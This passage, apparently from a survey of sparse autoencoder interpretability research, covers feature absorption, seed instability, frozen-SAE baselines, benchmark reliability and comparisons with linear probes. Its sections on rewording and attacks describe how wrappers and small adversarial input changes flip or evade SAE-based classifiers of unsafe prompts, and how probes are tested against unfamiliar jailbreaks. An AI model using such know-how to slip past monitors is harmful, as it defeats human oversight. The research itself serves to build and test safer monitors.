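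One latent seemed to mark words that start with S, but on "short" it did not fire, and a latent for the word "short" fired instead. The "short" latent's direction was only about a fifth as well aligned with the "starts with S" probe as the first latent's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of the probe direction to the residual stream. Ablating it affected the model's answer far more than ablating any other latent. When the researchers removed the probe direction from the latent before ablating it, the ablation no longer had a significant effect.

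They then counted such cases automatically. A word counted as absorbed if the probe identified its letter, none of the main latents for that letter fired, and a single other latent, partly aligned with the probe, had by far the largest effect when ablated. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and the rate was higher in wider and sparser SAEs. The true rate is probably higher than measured, because the count leaves out cases where the effect is spread across several latents or the main latent fires weakly. The method also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, by which point the model has moved the letter information to another token.

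More training data doesn't reliably reduce absorption. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) found that SAEs trained on 5 to 50 million tokens often had less absorption than those trained on 500 million.

### Splitting and the search for basic units

Absorption is a harmful form of splitting, but other splits do little damage. For example, one Gemma Scope SAE has separate latents for words that start with a lowercase "l" and words that start with a capital "L", and an inspector can use both. Splitting still raises the question of which dictionary size, if any, gives the model's real units.

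Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, looked for a *canonical* set of units, meaning a unique and complete set whose units can't be broken down further. They first compared SAEs of different sizes on GPT-2 by moving latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. If the reconstruction improved, the latent carried information that the smaller SAE had missed. An SAE with 1,536 latents had one for the phrase "make sure", and the 768-latent SAE had nothing similar. The larger SAE had 657 such latents, so the smaller SAE was incomplete.

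Larger SAEs have the opposite problem. Leask and colleagues give the example of a model that represents three colours and three shapes separately. A dictionary with six latents uses two of them to represent a blue square, while a dictionary with nine latents, one for each combination, uses only one. Using fewer latents lowers the sparsity penalty, so training favours the combined latents even though "blue square" is not a basic unit of the model.

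To test whether real latents are combinations like this, the group trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. It split the "Einstein" latent into parts for science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given only the descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o mini picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. This is good evidence that many latents are not basic units, but weaker evidence about what the basic units are, since the second SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions and included "Californian cities" among the parts of the latent for the Android operating system.

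In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) describe the underlying difficulty as a mismatch between the number of latents and the number of concepts. If an SAE has fewer latents than the model has concepts, it must leave some concepts out or make some latents cover several. If it has more, some latents will be dead or duplicates. Nobody knows the right number of latents for a layer of a real model. Zhang and Wang also found that the latents with the largest share of the total activation were systematically harder to interpret and more often redundant than the rest. An average over all latents hides this, even though inspectors will encounter those latents most often.

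### Different runs, different latents

If there were one correct set of latents and training reliably found it, SAEs that differ only in their random starting weights, or *seeds*, should end up with the same latents. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this with SAEs that had seen the same data in the same order. They paired each latent in one SAE with a latent in the other so that the pairs were as similar as possible overall. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both led to the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.)

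Two SAEs with about 33,000 latents, trained on an MLP in Pythia-160M, shared 42% of them, while two with 131,000 latents, trained on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, shared only 30%. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35% of latents still appeared in just one.

Some of the unshared latents were easy to interpret. One fired on abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and its label scored 0.865 on a scale from 0 to 1. The latent matched to it in the other SAE had a similarity of about 0.10 and fired on word fragments. An inspector with only the second SAE might never have found the citation latent.

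An SAE can also score well on the usual measures without having reproducible latents. Ghosh and colleagues compared SAEs trained on small samples with one trained on 500 million tokens. After 25 to 50 million tokens, reconstruction was generally very close to the larger run's. Yet in a BatchTopK SAE for Gemma 2 2B, only 2% of the latents closely matched the larger run's after 5 million tokens, and 29% after 50 million. The group also proved that the latents will eventually match under certain conditions. One condition is that all the best possible solutions contain the same latents, and researchers do not know whether this is true for real models.

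Disagreement between runs is less random than these percentages suggest. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. About 52% of latents were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. The unstable latents fired less often, and their labels more often described word fragments. Removing them damaged reconstruction and prediction much less than removing stable latents, even when the researchers removed four times as many to compensate for their lower activity.

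More training reduced the unstable share only to about 8%. The type of SAE made a bigger difference. With an L1 penalty, 81% of latents were stable and almost none were unstable, but the SAE explained 83% of the variance in the activations, compared with 89% for TopK. Paulo and Belrose had also found L1 SAEs more stable.

The unstable latents differed from run to run, but together they occupied much the same lower-dimensional region of activation space. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with synthetic data. They created 80 features with directions spread across a 32-dimensional space and another 20 that all lay in a single plane. The SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly. Latents for the other 20 reappeared in only about a quarter of the runs, even though the runs tended to recover the same plane. A plane has many equally good sets of axes, and each SAE seems to have learned a different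 one. A latent that disappears in a second run may therefore still reflect real structure, although this experiment does not prove that every unstable latent is unstable for this reason.

### The theory of atomic features

Both Leask et al. and Paulo and Belrose take their results as evidence against a single correct list of features. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that such a list could exist anyway. They assume that every activation is the sum of a few features from a fixed list, and that the features' directions overlap little enough for the features to be recovered from the activation. They prove that if the inputs are varied enough, no other dictionary can describe every activation exactly with fewer active latents. A dictionary with fewer latents in total would need at least twice as many active ones on some inputs. They call the features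 on this list *atomic*.

A real SAE has too few latents to represent the whole list of features. According to what Peng and colleagues call the recovery principle, an SAE with the right number of active latents will find the most common features in its training data, and a larger SAE will keep these and add rarer ones. They tested three predictions of this principle on SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents, doubling the size each time.

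| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| Many latents in a small SAE have a match in every larger one | About 70% of latents did, in SAEs with 4,096 latents |
| SAEs trained on different data share many latents | They shared 26–59%, while principal components shared at most 15% |
| Large enough SAEs have latents for both general and specific features | For prefixes, places and species, recovery at every level was best with 65,536 or 131,072 latents |

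The last prediction is the most surprising, because it implies that a general latent lost to splitting should come back. Peng and colleagues found this with the prefix "a". In the SAE with 512 latents, the best latent for this prefix fired on 96% of the "ab" cases. With 2,048 latents, the best latent fired on only 24%, because another latent now combined "a" with "ab". With 131,072 latents, the best latent fired on 95%.

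However, the dip disappeared when the group allowed the smaller SAEs as many active latents as the largest ones, so the cause may have been too tight a limit on active latents rather than dictionary size. This fits the dog example, where merging helps only if active latents are penalized or limited in number. But Chanin and colleagues concluded that changing size and sparsity was not enough to remove absorption from SAEs on the residual stream.

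The two studies looked at different kinds of activation, so neither study's results settle the question for the other kind. Peng and colleagues tested only two embedding models, Gemini Embedding 2 and Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B, which turn a whole text into one list of numbers for purposes such as search. They name residual streams, the activations that inspectors of chat models usually study, as a natural next step. The theory so far has little direct support for residual streams.

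Its guarantee is also fairly weak. If the frequency of features falls with the square of their rank, the number of features that an SAE is guaranteed to recover grows only with the square root of its size. SAEs did much better than this in simulations. Because the guarantee is weak, the theory is consistent with Paulo and Belrose's finding that larger SAEs share a smaller proportion of their latents.

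The condition about the right number of active latents matters a lot in practice. Lamsiyah and colleagues report an experiment by Chen and colleagues on synthetic data with 128 true features. TopK SAEs recovered 98.4% of the features when K, the number of active latents, was 20, but only 23.4% when K was 50. Chen and colleagues' own method, which sets target firing frequencies for groups of latents, recovered every feature when the targets covered the right range and 3.9% when they did not.

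Too few active latents can cause absorption, and too many can ruin recovery in another way. Developers cannot tell from reconstruction scores where to stop. When Gerasimov and colleagues raised the number of active latents (K) from 32 to 80 on GPT-2, the variance explained rose from 86% to 90%, but the share of unstable latents also rose, from 5% to 12%.

### Structure that single directions miss

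The arguments so far mostly assume that each feature has one direction, but some features may need more. Leask and colleagues cite earlier work by Engels and colleagues, who used a group of SAE latents to reconstruct GPT-2's activations for the days of the week and found that the reconstructions formed a circle.

If the seven days of the week are evenly spaced on a circle, an SAE could reconstruct them perfectly with one latent per day and L0 = 1. The latents would be easy to label, but the labels would not show that Sunday lies between Saturday and Monday. To find that out, an inspector would have to compare the decoder directions, which have a cosine similarity of 0.62 for neighbouring days and a negative one for all other pairs. Four latents pointing up, down, left and right could also reconstruct the whole circle, as could the same four after any rotation. Paulo and Belrose suggest that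 different seeds may settle on different ways of dividing such features into latents.

Peng and colleagues reply that curved shapes do not rule out atomic features. They show that single-direction features can form a curve if their activity is correlated, and in their SAEs small sets of latents recovered such shapes for dates and colour codes. The circle may therefore be made of simpler features, but an inspector who examines them one at a time will still miss it.

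An SAE's sum also has no term for what two features mean together. *Feature Integration Spaces* (Claflin, 2026) gives the example of "surprise", which suggests joy next to "birthday" and anxiety next to "diagnosis". Claflin added two components to an SAE for OpenLLaMA-3B, one that is linear in the latents and one that multiplies pairs of them. Training all parts jointly reduced the reconstruction error by 41%.

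Most of this gain came from the linear component, though, not from interactions. On a measure of how much the reconstruction disturbs the model's predictions, the linear component alone gave an improvement of 50.9% and the pairwise component alone gave 8.6%. Using both gave 51.9%, only one percentage point more than the linear component alone. Claflin also found a unit whose effect on the output depended on a combination of emotion and formality (p = 0.027), but this was one unit in one model. Interactions may well exist, but this experiment does not show that they account for much of what SAEs miss.

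Several designs build more structure into the dictionary. In a *nested* or *Matryoshka* SAE, the first few latents must reconstruct the activation on their own, as must each of a series of larger sets that include them. With the proportions Ghosh and colleagues used, a dictionary of 16,384 latents must reconstruct the activation from its first 512 latents, from its first 1,536, and so on up to the full set. If the animal latent is among the first 512 and the dog latent comes later, training encourages the animal latent to keep firing on dogs, because the smallest reconstruction cannot use the dog latent, but two latents in the same group can still merge.

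A related design trains one dictionary to work with several values of K. In Gerasimov and colleagues' comparison, it cut the unstable share from 10% to 3% but also lowered the variance explained from 89.2% to 87.6%. Lamsiyah and colleagues also list SAEs in which a parent latent controls whether its children can fire, and methods that look for whole subspaces or curved surfaces instead of single directions. Peng and colleagues expect large ordinary SAEs to make some of the hierarchical designs less necessary.

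### From known answers to a real model

Synthetic tests are most informative when an SAE fails them. If it cannot separate a few clean, known features, there is little reason to trust it to separate similar ones in a language model. Success is weaker evidence, because the researcher builds the synthetic activations as sums of separate directions, and real activations may not have that structure. For example, the combined features that Bolik and colleagues studied behaved as expected on synthetic data but not on real text.

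Agreement between runs cannot replace knowing the true features, because all the runs may make the same mistake. If the loss rewards absorption, 96 SAEs could all learn an animal latent that ignores dogs, and that latent would look fully stable. Stability does reflect something the model has learned, since the share of stable latents collapsed when Gerasimov and colleagues used a GPT-2 with random weights. But a stable latent could still mix two features or play no part in the model's answers.

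Reference answers for real models are also limited, because people choose which properties of the text to look for, and the model may organize the same information differently. Chanin and colleagues relied on probes for first letters, and Peng and colleagues relied on lists of prefixes, places and species.

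## Control experiments on labels and scores

Researchers can also test an SAE by comparing it with one that had less chance to learn the model's features. If the two get equally clear labels and equally high scores, those labels and scores are poor evidence that the first SAE learned the features.

### Random networks and frozen SAEs

In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on the activations of transformers with random weights and labelled the latents automatically. The latents were about as easy to interpret as those from trained transformers, and the usual measures of SAE quality were also broadly similar.

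A random network still gives different words different activations, so an SAE trained on it can learn a latent that fires on one particular word. The label for that latent may be accurate, but it describes the text rather than anything the network learned. A clear label therefore does not prove that a model has learned a concept. This result does not show that a trained model's latents also reflect only the text, and the stability test of Gerasimov and colleagues does distinguish trained networks from random ones.

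Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and removed some of the learning from the SAE instead. They trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on the middle of Gemma 2 2B and compared them with three restricted versions:

- With a *frozen decoder*, every latent keeps a random direction, and only the rest of the SAE learns.
- With a *soft-frozen decoder*, the directions can move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points.
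- With a *frozen encoder*, each latent responds to a random pattern in the activations, and the SAE learns only the firing thresholds and the decoder.

The table gives averages over three runs for BatchTopK SAEs with 160 active latents per token.

| SAE | Variance explained | Classifying text with one latent | Editing facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
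| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The editing test, RAVEL, measures whether an edit can change one fact without disturbing others, for instance by making the model place Paris in Japan while still giving French as the local language. The score averages success at changing the first fact and at preserving the rest, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5.

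The researchers also scored the labels of 200 latents by having GPT-4o mini use each label to predict which of 100 new passages activated the latent. Half of them did, so guessing would score 0.5. Labels for the fully trained SAE scored 0.90, and those for the soft-frozen one scored 0.88.

Korznikov and colleagues compared trained SAEs with their baselines 30 times across two models. The trained SAE explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons, and was significantly better on classification in 21 and on editing in 20. They conclude that the baselines match trained SAEs, but these results support a narrower conclusion.

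The soft-frozen SAE is also only partly random, because its directions can move toward real features. A direction made of 0.8 parts random start and 0.6 parts real feature satisfies the constraint and has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the feature. A random direction in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions would typically have a similarity of about 0.02. When the researchers tightened the constraint to 0.95, which allows a similarity of up to about 0.31, the editing score fell only to 0.68. With fully random directions it fell to 0.55, close to the score for doing nothing. Learned directions therefore seem to matter for editing, although they need to differ only slightly from random ones.

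The label scores also need careful interpretation. A label describes when a latent fires, which depends on the encoder, and the soft-frozen SAE's encoder is fully trained. With a random encoder, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7.

The classification result is the most troubling for an inspector because a dictionary of random directions came within 0.03 of the trained one. With tens of thousands of latents to choose from, some will track almost any concept by chance, so finding a latent that separates positive from negative reviews is weak evidence that the SAE has isolated sentiment.

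### Good reconstruction with the wrong features

Variance explained separates trained from frozen SAEs most clearly, but it is also unreliable. Korznikov and colleagues created synthetic activations in 100 dimensions from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time. They gave each SAE 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active latents to match the data.

When all 3,200 features were equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features; BatchTopK found 3. TopK recovered 99.9%, so the task was solvable. The researchers then made some features common and others rare, as in real text. All four designs now explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

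This fits Peng and colleagues' recovery principle, which holds that SAEs learn common features first, but here the SAEs missed most features despite having enough latents for all of them. The missed features are a concern for inspectors because a hidden behaviour may be rare. TopK's advantage may not carry over to language models, since frozen TopK SAEs also came close to the fully trained one on Gemma 2 2B.

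The synthetic features occurred independently, unlike real ones. Korznikov and colleagues therefore repeated the test on *SynthSAEBench*, whose features are correlated. TopK again did best, and the others again reconstructed well but recovered features poorly.

### What a label score can miss

Many label tests only check whether a label predicts when a latent fires. Zhang and Wang give the example of a latent that fires on mentions of Socrates and Los Angeles, which together make up about one token in 10,000. A random sample of test passages will probably contain neither. The incomplete label "Socrates" then gets a perfect score because the evaluator can correctly answer "does not fire" every time.

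Including passages that activate the latent helps, but a test that checks only whether the latent fired still ignores how strongly it fired. Zhang and Wang gave each of 80 synthetic features a correct description and a wrong one that swapped the strongly and moderately activating cases. Both descriptions covered the same cases, and the correct one scored higher on this kind of test for at most 22 of the 80 features.

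Their alternative takes one passage each from the latent's low, medium and high activation ranges and has a language model rank the three using only the label. This test chose the correct description for all 80 features. On real SAEs, the model ranked the passages correctly 61.8% of the time for the quarter of latents with the largest share of total activation and 64.1% of the time for the rest, compared with one time in six by guessing. The gap between the two groups is small, but in the median SAE the ten latents that fire most often account for 7.8% of all activation.

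Labels based on when latents fire can also hide what the latents have in common. In an SAE for Pythia-160M, one latent fires on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose", and they rarely fire together. Their decoder directions have a cosine similarity of 0.74. When Zhang and Wang added each direction to the model's activations, both usually raised the probability of the same next word. An inspector who ablated only one could wrongly conclude that the model did not need that direction.

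### Why a reasoning latent may be a phrase detector

An inspector who looks for reasoning latents by comparing activity on worked solutions and on ordinary text would also pick out latents that only detect phrases like "let me" and "wait", because these phrases are more common in worked solutions.

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026), Ma, Liang and colleagues show why sparsity might favour a cue phrase over the rest of the reasoning. Suppose every reasoning text produces a cue of strength 1 in one direction. The rest of the reasoning also has a total strength of 1, but it varies from text to text and is spread across 100 other directions, each with a typical strength of about 0.1. If the L1 penalty lowers every latent value by 0.3 and sets anything smaller to zero, the cue keeps a strength of 0.7, while the other directions register only when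 they exceed three times their typical strength. On average, less than 0.3% of their combined squared strength survives, even though the dictionary contains all the right directions.

This model is deliberately simple. If reasoning has recurring parts of its own, such as a direction for checking an earlier step, an SAE could learn latents for them, but whether it does needs to be tested.

### Token injection

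Ma and colleagues tested the phrase explanation directly. Their procedure works for any concept that an inspector can illustrate with texts:

1. Collect texts that contain the concept and texts that do not. Ma and colleagues used 1,000 of each, cut to 64 tokens.
2. Record each latent's highest activation on each text. Calculate *Cohen's d*, the difference between the two group averages divided by their pooled standard deviation, and keep the latents with the highest values. The group kept 100.
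3. For each latent, list the tokens, pairs and triples on which it fires most strongly.
4. Insert a few of them into texts without the concept. The group tried eight ways of doing this, such as putting three tokens at the start, scattering them or replacing random words.
5. Calculate d again, this time between altered and unaltered texts. The group counted a latent as at least weakly token-driven if its best result was statistically significant and d was 0.2 or more.

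A *configuration* is one combination of model, layer, reasoning dataset and ranking method. In the 14 main configurations, which covered two Gemma 3 models and a DeepSeek model, the share of candidate latents that responded to the inserted tokens ranged from 45% to 90%. Across all 22 configurations, the range was 43–96%.

These percentages include small effects. Large effects (d of at least 0.8) made up 23–66% of candidates in the main configurations and no more than 8% in the older Gemma 2 models. Taking the best of eight insertion methods also makes finding some effect more likely. An inspector who reuses the routine should insert the same number of unrelated tokens into another set of texts, to measure how much of the change comes from inserting any tokens.

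Even so, the effect can be large. In one layer of Gemma 3 12B, the candidate latents' average activation was 417 on ordinary text, 550 after insertion and 558 on real reasoning. The medians were 26, 69 and 144, so the last two averages are close largely because of a few very active latents.

### Searching for counterexamples

Some candidates did not respond to inserted tokens, but they could still depend on a style of writing. Ma and colleagues used Gemini 3 Pro to look for failures:

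1. Give a language model the latent's favourite tokens and several strongly activating passages, with the activation shown for each token. The language model proposes an explanation.
2. Have it write five passages that fit the explanation but lack the concept. Also have it rewrite five strongly activating passages in different words, with the reasoning intact.
3. Run all ten through the model under inspection. A passage without the concept counts as a false alarm if it activates the latent at more than half its highest value on reasoning texts. A rewrite counts as a miss if it stays below 5% of that value.
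4. Repeat for up to ten rounds, and stop after three false alarms and three misses.
5. Use all the results to write a more accurate description and decide whether the original label survives.

Ma and colleagues examined 248 of the remaining latents in the main configurations and another 126 in the additional ones, and none qualified as a reasoning latent. One fired on arithmetic problems written with "I need to" and "I should", and also on a plan for checking a car's tyres. When Gemini removed the first person from a problem about sharing 17 candies between two children, the solution remained but the latent barely fired. "First-person planning language" is therefore a better label for this latent than "reasoning".

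The test is severe because a search with up to 50 attempts of each kind will find exceptions to many useful labels, and it does not measure how often those exceptions occur in normal use. Some of the supposed non-reasoning passages are also debatable, since planning how to check tyres involves some reasoning. The experiment examined latents one at a time, so it does not rule out that a model represents reasoning across many latents together. It does show that greater activity on reasoning texts is not enough to establish that a latent represents reasoning.

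### Rewording, wrappers and attacks

A latent can also fail to fire on passages that closely resemble the ones that activate it. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) had language models write new texts that resembled a latent's activating examples. Many latents with a clear meaning often failed to fire on the new texts, and the problem was worse in larger dictionaries. Absorption may explain some of these failures.

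The text around a request can also change which latents it activates, even when the request's own wording stays the same. In *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, Mei and Ma (2026) altered 1,000 prompts by adding irrelevant context, putting them in a formatting wrapper, or making small changes to words and punctuation. They measured the latents at the same point in the request each time. In all 27 SAEs they tested, context and wrappers caused larger recurring changes than the small edits.

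The researchers then trained two simple classifiers to recognize unsafe prompts from SAE latents, one for Gemma 3 4B and one for Llama 3.1 8B. The classifiers still ranked prompts well after the prompts were altered, but 4.2–9.5% of their decisions flipped. Restoring only about 20 latents to their original values corrected roughly 72% of the classifiers' errors on altered prompts. Developers who build a filter on latents could therefore use a few known wrappers to find its weak points before release. The researchers restored the latents only inside the classifier, so the result does not show that the same latents control what the language model writes.

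Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, searched for small input changes that would manipulate selected latents, as an attacker might. They succeeded in most scenarios without changing the language model's own activations much, which suggests that the weakness lies largely in the SAE. A monitor that relies on a few latents could therefore miss a harmful request even though the model still represents it in much the same way.

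### The patching illusion

An edit can change the output through a path the model does not normally use, as in the earlier example of a model with three internal numbers. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) describe the general case in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*. A researcher runs the model on two inputs and copies the part of the activation that lies along a direction v from one run to the other:

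h′ = h + [(h_source − h) · v] v

Here v has length one. Suppose that v = (c + d)/√2, where c and d are at right angles and also have length one. The direction c differs between the two inputs, but no later part of the model reads it. The direction d can affect the output, but it has the same value on both inputs, so the model is not using it to tell them apart. If the inputs differ by Δ along c, the edit adds

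(Δ/√2) v = (Δ/2)(c + d)

The c part has no effect, but the d part changes the output, so the researcher may conclude that v carries the model's information about how the inputs differ.

Copying either direction alone would expose the illusion, because copying along c changes something the model doesn't use, and the activations don't differ along d. A researcher can split v into the part that later weights use and the part they don't, then copy only the first. If the effect disappears, the original edit was misleading. This test is easiest inside an MLP, where a single weight matrix takes input from all the neurons. Many later components take input from the residual stream, so it is harder to be sure that a direction there is unused.

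Makelov and colleagues found the illusion in real models on two tasks, naming the right person in a sentence and recalling a fact. The risk is probably greatest when researchers search for the direction or group of latents with the strongest effect, because this search can find unused paths as easily as real ones.

### SAEBench and its reliability

SAEBench is a set of tests for comparing SAEs. It covers reconstruction, absorption, how well latents match concepts, and how cleanly latents can be edited. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), Chanin examined six of the tests, using five runs on one unchanged SAE to show how much the scores vary by chance. The third column gives the smallest score difference between two SAEs, each scored once, that is unlikely to be noise.

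| Test | What it measures | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | How well a few latents classify text, on 5 datasets | 0.035 with one latent |
| sae-probes | The same, on 113 datasets | 0.004 with one latent |
| Autointerp | How well a generated label predicts firing | 0.016 |
| RAVEL | Whether an edit changes one fact and leaves others alone | 0.004 |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | How much bias a classifier loses when the researcher ablates the latents linked to it | 0.031 with 10 latents |
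| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Whether ablating the latents for one class harms only that class's classifier | 0.083 with 50 latents |

For TPP, the smallest reliable difference is almost as large as the average score, which was 0.094.

Chanin then scored SAEs as they trained. With 500 latents ablated, both SCR and TPP scores fell during training, as if an untrained SAE were better than a trained one. SCR scores also fell for two of the four SAEs at the test's standard setting of 10 latents.

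Chanin compared 35 SAEs with a perfect dictionary on synthetic data with known features. At the standard setting, 11 of the SAEs scored higher on SCR than the perfect dictionary. With 500 latents, SCR scores had a rank correlation of −0.64 with the true quality of the SAEs' dictionaries. TPP scores at the standard setting had almost no correlation with true quality (−0.03). Chanin advises against using either test.

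Sparse probing did much better, with correlations of 0.48 to 0.87 on most tasks that involved features the SAE had room to learn. But its scores hit a ceiling with 16 latents, where nearly every trained SAE classified single features with over 99% accuracy even though the average similarity between their directions and the true ones ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

The larger version, sae-probes, was the most reliable test overall, but it was still poor at detecting the effects of small design changes. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE from three seeds each. Only 7 of 34 measures showed differences between the variants that were clearly greater than chance, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On several of the remaining measures, a different variant scored best with each seed. A researcher who trained each variant once could easily report an improvement that came from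 the seed.

A repeatable score can still measure the wrong thing. RAVEL and Autointerp gave stable results, but Chanin could not check them against known features because both require real language. On these and other tests, Korznikov and colleagues' soft-frozen SAEs did nearly as well as trained ones.

### A training change meant to help

These results make it easier to judge proposed improvements. In *Improving Robustness in Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*, Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (2026) tried to stop SAEs from relying on words that often occur together. They replaced 30% of the tokens in the training text with "..." before running the language model, then trained a Matryoshka SAE on the resulting activations in the usual way.

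With 20 active latents, the absorption score (higher is better) rose from 86.1 to 88.5 on Pythia-160M and from 90.8 to 94.6 on Gemma 2 2B. With 80 or 160 active latents, Gemma's score fell slightly. The SAEs also improved at classifying text unlike their training data, by 1.5 points on Pythia and 2.4 on Gemma, but still did worse than classifiers that used the raw activations.

Some of the other gains are harder to trust. The largest, nearly 12 points, was on SCR. Sparse probing on Pythia improved by about 2 points, less than the 3.5 points needed, by Chanin's estimate, for a test with one latent. Masking may well reduce absorption in very sparse SAEs, but Narayanaswamy and colleagues did not test whether the new latents survive rewording or token injection.

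### Checks before believing a label

1. Score labels from a frozen SAE trained on the same activations. If they do as well, a high score adds little.
2. Test the label on new passages with weak, medium and strong activation, as well as on random text.
3. Insert the latent's favourite tokens into unrelated text, and insert other tokens as a control.
4. Search for false alarms and misses, and record how many attempts failed to produce one. If the label fails, try a narrower one.
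5. Reword the passages, then add irrelevant context and the wrappers that the application uses.
6. If the label implies that the latent affects the output, edit it and compare the effect with that of a random direction of equal size. Where possible, copy only the part that later layers read.
7. Train a second SAE from another seed and look for a latent that passes the same tests.

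## Task comparisons with simpler methods

A latent can pass all of these checks and still be less useful than a simpler method. Several groups have therefore compared SAEs with simpler methods on the same task, usually detecting a concept in a text or steering a model toward one.

### Detecting concepts in 113 datasets

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, the study by Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues that reported the Italy latent, covers 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a headline appeared on the front page. The researchers ran each text through Gemma 2 9B and took the last token's activation at layer 20. They trained ordinary probes directly on this activation. For an SAE probe, they encoded the activation with an SAE, picked the 16 or 128 latents whose average values differed most between the two classes, and fitted a logistic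 regression (a standard linear classifier) to those latents alone.

Anyone who tries many SAEs and reports the best test score will find some wins by luck. To avoid this, the group imagined a practitioner who tries every method, keeps the one that does best on separate validation data, and only then runs it on the test data. They checked whether this practitioner did better when SAE probes were added to logistic regression and four other standard classifiers. With enough balanced data, the practitioner chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average score fell slightly.

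The researchers tested SAEs under four difficult conditions. They expected SAEs to help more there, because a few meaningful latents should be less susceptible to misleading patterns than thousands of raw activation values.

| Condition | What the researchers changed | Effect of using SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No average improvement |
| Unbalanced classes | 5% to 95% positive examples | No average improvement |
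| Wrong labels | Up to half of the training labels flipped | No average improvement |
| Shifted test data | Eight test sets with, for example, translated text or altered names | Often worse than logistic regression |

A latent can fail when the data shifts. One latent detected the phrase "living room" in English texts with a score of 0.99 (0.5 is chance). When the researchers translated the texts into French, its score fell to 0.64 because it did not fire on the French phrase.

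An earlier Anthropic study had found a slight advantage for SAE probes using each latent's highest value anywhere in the text, not just on the last token. When Kantamneni's group did the same, the share of datasets on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. But the competing probes still used only the last token. When the group added a competing probe that learns which tokens to weight most heavily, the SAE share fell to 8.7%, so more than half of the apparent wins had depended on a weak baseline. The group also compared eight SAE designs. Newer designs did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant.

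A study by Gallifant and colleagues, also on Gemma models, was more favourable to SAEs, but it compared SAE classifiers only with last-token probes. Lamsiyah and colleagues warn that this may not fully explain the disagreement, since the two studies also differ in other ways.

### Harmful requests and unanswerable questions

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, published similar results in March 2025. They wanted a probe to recognize harmful requests even when the user added an unfamiliar jailbreak, which is text designed to get around a model's refusals. They trained probes on Gemma 2 9B with about 4,000 prompts and four jailbreaks, then tested them on different prompts and two new jailbreaks. Both sets included requests that only looked harmful. A training prompt might ask how many words a harmful text contained, and a test prompt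 might ask for synonyms of its key words.

A linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar kinds of prompt and about 0.999 on new ones. SAE probes that used a single latent could not fit the training set. Those that used about 20 latents did well on familiar kinds of prompt but distinctly worse on new ones. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations closed about half of the gap.

The comparison was slightly unfair to SAEs because the team had already used them to find accidental differences between the harmful and harmless prompts. The team removed these differences before training the linear probe, which might otherwise have learned them.

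Results were more mixed for a vaguer concept, whether a model can answer a question from the information it has. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025), Heindrich, Torr and colleagues trained single-latent and linear probes for Gemma 2 on SQuAD, a standard collection of passages and questions. On questions similar to the training set, the best latents were right about 80% of the time and the linear probe about 90%.

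Neither the linear probe nor the autoencoder latents transferred reliably to other kinds of question. Both did well on equations with missing values. On questions about the age of a named person, who might or might not be famous, the probe did badly and a few latents did much better. The latents did badly on yes-or-no questions about a passage. Combining several latents improved results on SQuAD but not on the other datasets.

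The dictionary contained good latents for some of these other questions, but the search on SQuAD had not selected them. To find them, a developer would need labelled examples of the new kind of question, and could use those examples to train a new probe.

### Why a fitted probe usually wins

A linear probe scores an activation h as w · h plus a constant, and training chooses the direction w that best separates the labelled examples. An SAE splits h into a reconstruction ĥ and an error e, so the same score has two parts:

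w · h = w · ĥ + w · e

A probe trained only on an SAE's reconstructions cannot use information left in the reconstruction error. SAE training does not use the concept labels, so information about the concept can end up in that error. Smith and colleagues measured this loss by training linear probes on reconstructions. These probes scored 0.002 lower than ordinary probes on familiar test data, but 0.048 lower on new jailbreaks and prompts.

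An SAE probe with a few latents also leaves out the rest of the dictionary, and absorption makes this worse. In the earlier dog example, an SAE probe for animals needs the dog latent as well as the animal latent. If otters also have their own latent and there are no otters in the training examples, the SAE probe will miss them, but a linear probe along the animal direction would still detect them.

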